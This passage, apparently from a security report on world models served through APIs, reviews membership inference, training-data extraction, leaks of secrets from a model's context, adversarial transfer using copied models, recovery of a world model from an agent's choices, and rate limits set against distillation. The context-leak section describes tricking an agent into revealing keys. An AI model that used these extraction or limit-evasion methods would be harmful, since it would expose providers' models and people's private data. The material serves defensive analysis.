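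There are other explanations, though. An approach from the right might really be less predictable, perhaps because a cable hangs there. A model can also be confidently wrong about things it has never seen. An attacker could rule out some of these explanations by comparing mirror-image scenes. No experiment seems to have tested how much of a policy an attacker can recover this way.

### Whether a recording was in the training data

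Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A hospital patient or a stranger might want to know whether a robot company used footage of the patient's room. The closest detailed results are about robot policies. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) took three models that turn a camera image and an instruction into robot actions, trained each on half of a set of recorded demonstrations, and held back the other half.

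Their simplest attack needs only the model's actions. The attacker gives the model the image and instruction from one moment in a recording, then compares the action it returns with the recorded one. A very close match suggests that the recording was in the training data. Such tests are usually scored by AUC, which here is the chance that a random training example gives a closer match than a random example from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.92 for the model OpenVLA and 0.97 for π0-fast.

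Whole demonstrations were easier to identify. On OpenVLA, a test using only the smoothness of the generated movements reached an AUC of 0.999 without requiring the attacker to know the recorded actions. The same test averaged only about 0.61 on π0-fast, so smoothness is not a reliable sign.

These scores come from a setting that favours the attacker. Each OpenVLA model trained repeatedly on roughly 200 demonstrations, and half of the test examples came from the training data. An attacker searching a large archive would get less reliable results. On OpenVLA, the action test caught about 70 per cent of training examples while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. At those rates, if only 100 of 100,000 examples were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 70 and wrongly flag 999. A positive result is more reliable for someone who already has good reason to suspect that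 a particular recording was used.

A similar test for a world model would start from a recording of a robot at work. The attacker would send the first image and the recorded actions, then compare the returned video with the original recording. Runway's robotics kit accepts these inputs, but Oasis 3 does not, because it starts from text. The attacker would also need similar recordings that were definitely not in the training data, because a simple scene is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it.

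*VidLeaks* (2026) found three text-to-video models highly vulnerable to membership inference, which gives some reason to expect this to work, although those models take only a text description as input, not actions. A general world model that saw each of its millions of clips only a few times would probably give weaker signals than OpenVLA did. A version that a provider has fine-tuned on one customer's small dataset is much closer to what Peng and colleagues tested. They found that the leak appeared early in fine-tuning, with AUC on one benchmark rising from 0.50 to 0.80 in the first 1,000 steps.

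### Getting the scene back

Some models reproduce parts of their training data. Wang and Luan note that diffusion and language models can regenerate training examples when prompted or sampled repeatedly. According to *VMDT* (2025), which tests the trustworthiness of video models, image generators may reproduce a training picture when the prompt resembles its original caption, and video models have similar weaknesses. An attacker could send a world model the same prompt many times and see whether nearly the same room keeps appearing. That would suggest memorisation, although without the original footage the attacker could not be sure the room exists.

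A world model that accepts a starting image allows a more targeted attempt to recover training data. For example, someone could photograph the front door of a house from the street, upload the picture and send the command to go inside. The model will generate a hallway that is almost certainly invented, but it might be the real one if footage of that house was in the training data.

Nobody seems to have tried extracting training data from a commercial world model. The closest experiment, in *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), studied models that predict where people will go next. Given the beginning of a person's route, the models could sometimes reconstruct parts of that person's movements that the attacker had not seen, and the routes they had memorised most strongly were easier to extract. These models predict places rather than pictures, but like a world model, they continue a sequence from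 its opening, which is what a customer requests with every rollout.

### Personal habits

Fine-tuning a robot for one person can make its behaviour reflect that person's preferences. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) starts from the premise that anyone who can run a personalised policy can watch what it does and infer what its user likes. Simple preferences are easy to infer. For example, if a kitchen robot leaves the onions out of every hamburger, its owner probably doesn't like onions. The paper does not measure how accurately outsiders can infer preferences.

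One remedy ties the robot's personal behaviour to a key, such as a password. Without the key, the robot falls back on its general policy. In a study with 12 people, a robot arm made each person's sandwich order using the right key, a random key and a key with one wrong bit. With the wrong keys, the method revealed fewer orders than two alternatives did, but only one of the differences was statistically significant.

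Gong and colleagues describe a related leak in a model for surgical robots. For each surgeon, the model stored a list of numbers that encoded style and skill well enough to tell surgeons apart. Reading these numbers requires access to the model's internal representations, so an API that returned hidden states might expose them, but one that returned only video would not.

The same concern should apply to a world model fine-tuned on footage of one household. If the people it generates always put their keys in the same drawer, the real family may do so too. This inference extends the robot results to a different kind of model, and the risk matters only if the provider lets someone outside the household query the fine-tuned model.

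### Secrets in the context

*False Prophets* examines a leak unrelated to training data. It studies text-based world models. An agent proposes a terminal command, and the world model predicts what the terminal would print, so the agent can check the result before running the command.

Suppose the agent writes a temporary access key to a file, uses the key and deletes the file. The file is gone from the real machine, but the world model's context still holds the session record, including the key. If a later command tries to read the file, the predicted output might contain the key. The attacker usually can't see that output because it goes to the agent. Imgrund and colleagues point out that the attacker could trick the agent into repeating it, or could get the agent to run a command only if the key has a certain property. The second method would reveal one yes-or-no answer per attempt.

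Imgrund and colleagues inferred this risk from how such systems work and did not measure it. They tested whether two models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, could predict the output of 700 awkward scripts. One group of scripts contained hidden instructions, which an attacker might use to get at the context. Both models did best on that group, with Qwen-AgentWorld predicting 96 per cent of the outputs correctly and Code World Model 55 per cent. Imgrund and colleagues knew of no public agent system that relied on a world model.

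The leak requires a session that contains one party's secrets and accepts another party's commands. A customer alone in a session can recover only what they put there. A provider that keeps a memory of earlier episodes, one of the parts on Parmar's list, should therefore keep a separate memory for each customer. Video models could have the same problem. If a robot's camera passes a whiteboard and someone then wipes the board, a model that remembers the earlier frames could still generate the writing for whoever steers the session next.

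### Using a copy to attack the original

A copy can also help someone prepare an attack on the original system. An attacker can test inputs on the copy in private and use its gradients, whereas testing thousands of inputs on the served model costs money and is logged. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists attack preparation among the uses of extracted language models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), which concerns attacks on robot policies, notes that attackers can do without the victim's gradients when attacks transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another.

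Behzadan and Hsu measured it for their imitated CartPole agents. In each state, they looked for a tiny change to the state's numbers that would alter the imitator's action, then gave the altered state to the original agent. The table shows the average number of times per 500-step episode that the original also changed its action, over 100 episodes.

| Transitions recorded | DQN | A2C | PPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
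| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

With 5,000 transitions, the attack worked on about a third of steps against every agent. For the DQN agent, five times as much data raised the number of successes more than fiftyfold. Behzadan and Hsu did not report how often random changes of the same size would have worked, so some of the successes may only reflect agents that were easy to disrupt. In Pong, Chen and colleagues found that attacks prepared on a copy worked on the original more often when both used the same type of algorithm, so guessing the algorithm correctly helps here too.

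An attacker can also use an imitation to choose when to attack. In another of Behzadan and Hsu's experiments, an attack planned using an imitation of a DQN agent made the original lose about 491 points per episode while altering only seven observations. The experiment generously assumed that every alteration produced exactly the action the attacker wanted.

All of this evidence concerns policies in simple games. An attacker would use a copied world model for a different purpose, to find situations where the served model predicts a safe outcome but the real outcome is bad. Copies of image classifiers reproduced the originals' mistakes less reliably than their correct answers, so an attacker would probably have to check each discovery against the original. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a copy. Imgrund and colleagues had a free language model write their 700 scripts, and Qwen-AgentWorld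 predicted the wrong output for just over half of them. For scripts that depended on conditions outside the machine, such as the state of the network, it was wrong 95 per cent of the time. A copy is more useful when the served model rarely makes mistakes or its provider watches the logs closely.

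## What an agent's choices reveal about its world model

A provider could refuse to serve rollouts and serve only an agent. The customer states a goal, the API returns the agent's next action, and the world model stays on the server. The customer can copy the agent's policy by imitating its actions, but this doesn't copy the dynamics. To learn about the dynamics, the customer can offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. A good agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice indicates which goal is more probable under its world model.

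Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that enough of an agent's choices determine an approximate world model. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues solve the remaining case, finding the world model from a policy and its goals. The evidence here is mostly theoretical, with supporting experiments in small simulated worlds.

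### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. A real workbench can violate the last condition, because an arm that smashes a cup can't return to a state where the cup is whole. The agent must see the full state and always choose the same action in the same circumstances.

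A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state at some point, taking a certain action there and getting a certain outcome on the next step. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A composite goal is a set of these sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

The agent can fall short of the best possible policy, within a limit set by its failure rate δ. For every composite goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

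Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let P̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For any maximum depth n above 1, the theorem guarantees

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When the failure rate δ is small and the goal depth n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). For any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows, so an accurate model can be extracted even from a rather poor agent if it stays equally competent at very long goals. The bound is looser for rare transitions, relative to their probability. With a perfect agent and a depth of 201, the bound for a transition of probability 0.001 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself.

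Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent competent only at one-step goals need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. If every action has the same chance of success, the agent's choices can be the same whether that chance is 10 or 90 per cent.

### Finding the switching point

Suppose the gripper is above the block, and closing it produces a firm grip with probability 0.7, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker gives the agent a goal with two branches. It can move left and then attempt ten grasps, with at most k succeeding, or move right and then attempt ten grasps, with more than k succeeding. It has to return to the same starting state between grasps. The first move commits the agent to a branch, so the attacker needs to observe only that move and can abandon the task before any grasp.

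The attacker repeats the question with different values of k. The number of firm grips in ten tries follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k firm grips | More than k firm grips | First move of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The agent switches at k = 7, so the attacker estimates the probability as 7/10, or 0.7. This matches the true probability exactly, but partly by luck. A perfect agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741, so the attacker learns only that the probability is in that range. With 100 tries the agent switches at 70, and the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. For a perfect agent, the width of the range is roughly one divided by the number of tries.

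An imperfect agent may choose the wrong branch when the two branches' chances of success are close. At k = 7, moving right would cut its chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38, a relative loss of 38 per cent, so any agent with a failure rate below 0.38 still has to switch at 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More tries also narrow the range in which a wrong choice lowers the chance of success only slightly. The number of firm grips typically varies by about 1.4 in 10 tries and 4.6 in 100, so that range shrinks from about 14 per cent of the scale to under 5 per cent.

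A goal with ten tries has depth 21, with one subgoal for the first move and two for each try. For m tries, the theorem's bound is √(P(1 − P)/(m(1 − δ))). For this grasp and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.145 with 10 tries and 0.046 with 100, both much looser than the ranges above.

Richens and colleagues point out that the attacker can find the switch much faster by binary search than by trying every k. Each question halves the remaining range, so the search takes about 4 calls for 10 tries and 7 for 100.

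### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, with weaker guarantees, in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned a world model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only their choices. This setup closely resembles a provider hiding a world model behind a planner. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities over ten agents for each amount of training.

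| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still worked well for the better-trained agents, whose average failure rate was low. Raising the goal depth beyond about 50 barely reduced the error, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own world models, which more queries could not correct.

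### Random choices and hidden states

Many agents choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that fails half the time could be tossing a coin for every choice, which would reveal nothing about its world model. The guarantee is weaker for them, but the difference shrinks with more tries. For the grasp, with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.34 instead of 0.15 with 10 tries, and 0.020 instead of 0.015 with 1,000.

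*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random choices and requires only a low average failure rate, which is closer to what happened in the experiment. One version of its bound limits the average error to about 1.73/√m + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/m, where δ̄ is the average failure rate. The 1.5δ̄ term doesn't shrink with more tries, so an average failure rate of 0.04 adds 0.06 to the bound however deep the goals are. Nayebi's estimate also uses the probability of each choice, so an attacker who sees only single actions has to repeat every question to estimate those probabilities.

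Hidden states are a bigger obstacle. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds when the agent sees only partial observations, but the goals must be defined in terms of the true states. A customer would have to ask for the block to reach a particular spot behind the bowl, and somebody would have to know whether it got there, even if no camera could see it. Cifuentes notes that if goals are defined only in terms of observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the agent's choices reveal nothing about those dynamics.

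Nayebi's alternative recovers predictions about observations. The attacker names some actions and an event the camera could record, such as the block falling off the bench. The agent then chooses between betting on that event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the attacker offers ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that correctly puts the event's probability at 0.7 prefers the bet to the first seven lotteries, so the attacker estimates the probability as 7/10. With a perfect agent, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. The attacker has to repeat the procedure for every event and every history, but it recovers the kind of prediction that the provider withheld by not serving rollouts.

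### Agents that are good at only some goals

An imperfect agent is probably better at some tasks than others, and its failures compound over longer goals. If it achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on one task, and its attempts are independent, it achieves less than half of the best possible rate at doing the task seven times in a row. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of compounding to prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed level below 1 as goals get longer. They therefore ask what its choices reveal about one transition at a time. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) presents a related theorem, in which an agent competent at a limited set of intended outcomes encodes a partial world model covering the actions involved.

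Lu and colleagues offer the agent a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For the grasp with ten tries, a perfect agent prefers seven to six and seven to eight, which places the probability between 7/11 and 8/11. If the agent's failure rate on such goals is at most δ, and δ is below one half, the error is at most

1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With 100 tries and a failure rate of 0.01, this limits the error for the grasp to 0.007, compared with 0.046 under the original bound. The advantage disappears for less reliable agents and long goals. As the number of tries grows, neighbouring counts become almost equally likely, so a slightly unreliable agent can choose the wrong one over a wide range. At a failure rate of 0.1, the original bound becomes tighter at about 300 tries.

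The attacker must also know which transitions the agent understands. Lu and colleagues select them with a filter that compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. An auditor with a trusted simulator can apply this filter, but an attacker who already had those probabilities would have little reason to extract them. In a simulated world with 20 states, 5 actions and n = 100, only 7.3 per cent of the tested transitions passed the filter at a permitted failure rate of 0.01, and 29.2 per cent passed at 0.10.

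Without such a check, an attacker can recover a wrong model and not notice. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, if a robot never opens a drawer because it is bad at opening drawers, an attacker might wrongly conclude that the drawer is stuck.

### Whether a customer could do this

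None of these theorems shows that a commercial API would accept the necessary goals. A robot agent trained on instructions such as "put the block in the bowl" has not been trained to signal, by moving left or right, whether it expects more than seven of its next ten grasps to succeed. If it ignores the question or answers at random, it violates the competence assumption and the attacker learns nothing reliable. An agent built on a language model might understand the question, but its answer would be useful only if it matched the predictions that guide its actions.

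The original goals can also be enormous. Written out in full, the choice between "at most seven" and "more than seven" successes in ten tries lists all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. For 100 tries there are about 10³⁰. Cifuentes proved that goals with only two sequences are enough for a deterministic agent. The attacker can ask whether the agent would rather attempt several successes in a row or one failure. If each try succeeds with probability 0.7, three successes in a row have a chance of 0.34 and a single failure 0.30, so the agent chooses the successes. Four in a row have a chance of 0.24, so it chooses the failure. Those two answers place the probability of success between 0.682 and 0.724.

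The number of calls an attacker needs depends on how much of the model they want. A full copy needs one search for each combination of state, action and next state, so the ten-by-ten grid with four pushes needs 40,000 searches. At 1,000 tries, each search takes 10 calls, for a total of 400,000. With a perfect agent, the total variation distance would be at most 0.05 for every push. Sampling the grid's transitions directly took 4 million calls to reach the same figure on average. Questioning the agent takes fewer calls because its choices reflect a probability it has already worked out, while each sampled transition is a single random outcome. This saving requires an agent that chooses perfectly on goals of depth 2,001. For the robot arm with a trillion states, a full copy would take about 4 × 10²⁴ searches.

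An attacker who wants only a few numbers has a much easier task than one who wants to copy the whole model. With goals of 100 tries, seven questions to a perfect agent would measure the chance of a slip to within one percentage point, compared with about 1,600 rollouts. If the agent's failure rate were 0.1 and the true chance of a slip 0.2, the same seven questions would guarantee an error of at most about four points. A provider that serves only an agent may therefore be well protected against wholesale copying and still reveal the odds of a particular failure after only a few questions, if its agent can handle them.

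### Whose world model the attacker gets

The theorem compares the recovered probabilities with those of the real environment, not with the provider's model. It proves that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, but not that the agent stores those dynamics in a separate model or uses them to plan. An attacker with a similar robot could learn the same facts by trying the grasps on it.

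Someone who wants a working simulator may be better served by facts about the environment than by a faithful copy of the served model. Recovering the served model's mistakes requires a different assumption, that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers that model, errors included. An agent that plans carefully with its world model may satisfy this condition, but one that relies on trained habits may not.

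Even a complete record of an agent's ordinary behaviour can fail to determine its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. The paper constructs two internal models that fit all the observed data equally well. When a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other. An attacker who had only watched the AI treat ordinary patients couldn't tell which treatment it would choose for such a patient.

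An auditor can test whether an agent's choices reveal the provider's model by using a case where that model is known to be wrong. Suppose the model gives a 20 per cent chance of a slip, but the real arm drops the block 35 per cent of the time. If the agent's choices switch at a point that implies 20 per cent, the attacker is recovering the provider's model. If they switch at a point that implies 35 per cent, the agent has learned about the slip from another source, and its choices reveal how the real arm behaves.

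## Setting rate limits and query budgets

Parmar's checklist for organisations that build or run world models limits each principal (the account, key or organisation to which a provider attributes queries) to fewer than 1,000 API queries an hour. Under the checklist's test, an attacker's copy should reach less than 60 per cent of the original's accuracy. Parmar calls these criteria "indicative starting points" and cites two surveys for them, one on copying language models and one on reconstructing training data. Neither figure is based on an experiment with a world model.

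The limits and prices in this section come from commercial world models. The evidence on how accurate a copy can be comes from image classifiers, and the evidence on attackers with many accounts comes from language models.

### What 1,000 calls an hour allows

Copying the ten-by-ten grid world took about 4 million transitions. If each call returns one step, an attacker who sends 1,000 calls an hour needs 4,000 hours, or five and a half months. If each call returns a 100-step rollout, the attacker needs only 40,000 calls, which take 40 hours.

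The 40-hour figure assumes that the rollouts cover the states evenly. If the attacker also wants the hard-to-reach corner from the earlier example and can't start a rollout there, they need 400 million steps, which take 4,000 hours even in 100-step rollouts. The same cap can delay an attacker by two days or by half a year, depending on the horizon and starting states that the provider allows.

On a live service, a cap of 1,000 calls can be far too strict. Oasis 3 returns four time steps per call and generates 22 a second, so one customer driving in real time makes 5.5 calls a second and would reach the cap in about three minutes. The same cap would be too loose for Genie 4 if each call opened a full two-minute session, because 1,000 calls would return 2.88 million frames.

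An hourly cap also resets every hour, so an account that stays just under 1,000 calls an hour can make nearly 24,000 a day and 8.8 million a year. Parmar's claim that a few thousand queries give a copy with about 80 per cent fidelity has weak support. If it were right, an attacker could make such a copy with 3,000 queries in about three hours without breaking Parmar's own limit.

### Why 60 per cent is a poor test

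For image classifiers, one hour's allowance is often enough to exceed 60 per cent. The table gives the results of the smallest attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues, which used 1,000 queries, on three target models that were 92 to 97 per cent accurate.

| Copy's network | Pictures sent as queries | Copy's accuracy | Share of the original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained from scratch | The original's training pictures | 48–50% | 49–55% |
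| Larger, already trained on other pictures | The original's training pictures | 82–83% | 85–90% |
| Larger, already trained on other pictures | Similar pictures from another dataset | 69–73% | 75–76% |
| Larger, already trained on other pictures | Computer-generated pictures | 66–67% | 69–72% |

An auditor who tried only the small network would report that the provider had passed, even though the same provider fails with the larger network against an attacker who has no real pictures. An audit of a world model should likewise give the attacker a good public video model to start from.

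A public model may exceed 60 per cent accuracy before the attacker sends any queries, so a rate limit can't guarantee that a copy stays below that threshold. If four in five grasps succeed, even a model that always predicts "success" will be 80 per cent accurate. A provider should instead limit how much the copy improves on a control model built without the API.

### What to count

A provider should count the amount of simulation it returns instead of the number of calls or connections. Transitions are the natural unit if the API returns lists of numbers, and seconds suit video because customers already pay by the second. In Odyssey's API, a cap on connections would protect the hardware, because opening a connection reserves a graphics processor, but it would not limit the number of rollouts, because one connection can carry many streams in succession.

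The budget should count only the seconds that reach the customer. According to 凤凰网, Genie 4 keeps generating and charging after a customer closes the page or loses the connection, until the customer's program sends a stop command. Counting those seconds would penalise an honest customer whose script had crashed.

The provider needs to count distinct starting scenes separately, because varied scenes make the same amount of video more useful to an attacker. Two files can differ by a few pixels and show the same bench, so the provider has to group scenes that look alike. It can do this by running the scenes through its own encoder and measuring how close their hidden states are.

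In the earlier example, a saved state cut the attacker's transitions from 1,020 to 70. If the provider counts only new transitions, the attacker can therefore collect about 15 times as much of this kind of data as the budget was meant to allow. The provider could also count all the steps leading up to each branch, but that would quickly use up the budgets of honest customers whose planners compare many actions from the same moment. Capping the number of branches per saved state would probably do less harm.

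Limits on repeated requests need similar care. If a customer can repeat the same starting state and actions only 100 times, their estimate of a 20 per cent chance of slipping has a standard error of four percentage points. This imprecision would hinder an attacker, but also a safety engineer who needs an accurate probability for a rare accident.

All of these counts need a long-term total as well as an hourly rate, and the total should not reset when the provider updates the model. Old rollouts remain useful if the new version behaves much like the old one, and attackers notice updates. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax to copy Anthropic's language model Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

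If the provider also serves a capable agent, a handful of questions may be enough to estimate the odds of a single event, so no usable query budget protects those odds.

### How much an honest robotics customer uses

Nobody appears to have published how much simulation robotics customers consume, so the estimates below start from the jobs they do.

Suppose a robotics firm wants to know whether a new policy that succeeds on 85 per cent of grasps is better than an old one that succeeds on 80 per cent. With 1,000 rollouts of each policy, the difference has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each rollout lasts 20 seconds, testing one policy takes 5.6 hours of video. The table repeats this calculation for larger jobs and gives their price at Oasis 3's rate of $0.02 a second.

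| Job | Amount of simulation | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one policy | 1,000 rollouts of 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | $400 |
| Compare eight policies | 8,000 rollouts | 44 hours | $3,200 |
| Make a training set | 10,000 rollouts | 56 hours | $4,000 |
| Train a policy by trial and error inside the model | 10 million steps at 10 a second | 278 hours | $20,000 |
| Test a new policy every week for a year | 52,000 rollouts | 289 hours | $20,800 |

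Every job in the table except a single policy test falls within the range suggested earlier for a first extraction test, tens to about a thousand hours. DIAMOND's Counter-Strike simulation was trained on 87 hours of play. Comparing eight policies takes about half that much video, and a year of weekly tests takes more than three times that much. A provider therefore can't set a limit on hours that admits all of these customers and excludes an attacker.

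Counting distinct scenes only partly separates attackers from legitimate customers. A firm testing policies will often reuse the same few hundred scenes so that its results are comparable, while an attacker generally wants new ones. But Runway promotes its synthetic data as a way to add new objects, task instructions and surroundings to a customer's existing recordings. A firm making that kind of training set wants as much variety as an attacker does.

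The cap on calls would slow some of these customers much more than others. Under Parmar's limit, a firm that received a whole rollout per call could test a policy in about an hour. If each call returned only four time steps, as with Oasis 3, a 20-second rollout would take 110 calls, and the same test would take about 110 hours.

### Published limits and official guidance

The most detailed published limits are Genie 4's. 凤凰网, citing the technology site Unite.AI's account of Google's guide, lists the simultaneous-session and daily-request limits for three paid tiers and reports that there is no free tier. In the last two columns, each request is assumed to open one full 120-second session.

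| Tier | Simultaneous sessions | Requests a day | Most video in a day | Days to collect 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1.7 hours | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 250 | 8.3 hours | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 33 hours | 3 |

The lowest tier slows an attacker considerably, but it also rules out most of the robotics jobs above. Testing one policy would take 1,000 requests, or 20 days, because a 20-second rollout counts as one request, the same as a two-minute rollout. The highest tier allows the test in a day, but it also lets anyone who can pay $36,300 collect 100 hours of rollouts in three days.

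Other providers explain their limits as a way to share hardware. World Labs' *Rate limits* says the limits protect capacity and keep the service available to everyone. The company limits how often a customer can start generating a world and offers higher throughput to approved accounts. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* offers businesses reserved capacity and volume discounts across the Gemini API. Limits like these can slow extraction, but a provider that sets them by how many processors it has has no reason to expect them to match the amount of data needed to copy a model. It would also tend to raise them as it buys more processors.

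Official guidance offers little help with choosing a query limit. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers 16 tactics and 84 techniques, including model extraction. Parmar points out that it doesn't treat the dynamics model as a separate target, and proposes listing extraction of the dynamics under its "exfiltration" tactic. The security organisation OWASP lists ten major risks for language-model applications, and Parmar applies the entry on disclosing sensitive information to attacks that reconstruct a world model's training data. According to Parmar, the US standards agency NIST lists model extraction as a risk in its guidance on generative AI and recommends adversarial testing before deployment. The hourly cap and the 60 per cent test are Parmar's additions.

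### Thousands of accounts

A limit on each account does little against an attacker who has thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The average was therefore about 670 exchanges per account over the entire period, which Parmar's limit would have allowed each account to send in an hour. Usage varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have collected thousands of exchanges from a typical one, but even that many would fit within a day's allowance.

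A later campaign was larger but spread just as thinly across accounts. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account would have averaged about 26 exchanges a day, roughly a thousandth of what Parmar's limit permits.

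Per-account limits would do little to protect a world model from an attacker with many accounts. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If an attacker divided 100 hours of driving rollouts equally among 20,000 accounts, each would have to generate only 18 seconds. A provider couldn't set the limit below that without making the service useless to ordinary customers.

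The person using an account may not intend to copy the model. Uren describes a grey market in which intermediaries resell access to American language models to students, programmers and companies in China. Some intermediaries keep their customers' requests and the answers, and sell these records to model developers. A customer could therefore stay within every limit, use the service only for ordinary work, and still contribute to a copy. World models are newer and have fewer users, so a comparable market for them may not exist yet.

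A provider can apply its limits to a group of accounts if it has evidence that one organisation controls them. It can also set one limit shared by all unapproved customers, which doesn't depend on knowing who they are. Suppose the unapproved customers of a specialist robot model share 10 hours of simulation a month. Collecting 40 hours would then take at least four months, however many accounts the attacker opened. But the attacker could use up the whole allowance every month and leave nothing for genuine new customers. A shared limit therefore suits a specialised model with few trial users better than a popular consumer service.

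### Comparing the ways to limit use

Providers can combine several kinds of limit, and each has a different weakness.

| Limit | What it prevents | Cost to honest customers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cap | Collecting a large dataset before staff notice | Large overnight jobs take longer | A patient attacker collects for months |
| Lifetime budget | Slow collection through one account | Long projects stop until staff approve more | A new account starts from zero |
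| Shorter sessions | Collecting very long rollouts | Long tasks no longer fit | Many attackers prefer short, varied rollouts |
| Higher price | Very large or careless collection | Everyone pays more | A narrow copy may need only a few thousand dollars' worth |
| Identity checks | Casual use of duplicate accounts | Delay, and handing over personal documents | Intermediaries can supply verified accounts |
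| Higher limits for approved customers | Anonymous bulk collection | Small firms wait or go without | An approved customer can still train a copy |
| Computational puzzles | Very cheap automated requests | Extra delay and electricity | The puzzles cost far less than the video |

Shortening sessions may be the least disruptive of these for some services. According to 凤凰网, Google advises that Genie 4's worlds are most consistent in the first 45 to 90 seconds. Cutting the session limit from 120 seconds to 90 would remove the least reliable part of each session and reduce an account's maximum daily video by a quarter. The protection is also modest, because an attacker on the highest tier would need four days instead of three to collect 100 hours.

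A price high enough to deter extraction would also drive away customers. Decart would have to charge $2.78 a second for 100 hours of Oasis 3 to cost $1 million, and at that price testing one robot policy would cost about $56,000 instead of $400. A provider could raise the price for heavy use alone, but that would mainly affect its best customers, who usually expect a discount. Attackers who buy through intermediaries also pay less than the list price. Uren reports that users in China can access Claude for as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price.

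Identity checks make each extra account harder to get, so they help more when an attacker needs many accounts. They haven't closed the market in language-model access, where, according to Uren, intermediaries have found ways around phone verification, payment requirements and even live biometric checks. Weak checks on special programmes can also undermine strict ones elsewhere. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because those were the routes most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. A world-model provider that gives free credits to university robotics labs should expect the same problem.

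A computational puzzle makes the customer's machine do some work before the server answers, such as finding a number that produces a certain pattern when run through a standard scrambling function (a hash). The machine has to try many numbers, but the server can check the answer almost instantly. Puzzles make sense for protecting a cheap service from millions of automated requests, but they add little to the price of video. If each 20-second rollout required a minute of work on one processor core, 100 hours of video would take 300 core-hours, or about $15 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. The video would cost $7,200. A harder puzzle would cost the attacker more, but on a live service the machine would have to solve it before the next call, which for Oasis 3 leaves less than a fifth of a second.

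### From an estimate to an allowance

To set a budget, the provider starts with the smallest amount of data that produces an unacceptably accurate copy. Suppose this is the 40 hours of rollouts that gave a copy with an error of 0.10 in the earlier example. The provider might divide the 40 hours by four, in case an attacker chooses queries more cleverly than its own engineers did, and limit each customer to 10 hours. The safety factor is a judgement, and the provider should repeat the experiment when better public models appear, since these could reduce the amount of data an attacker needs.

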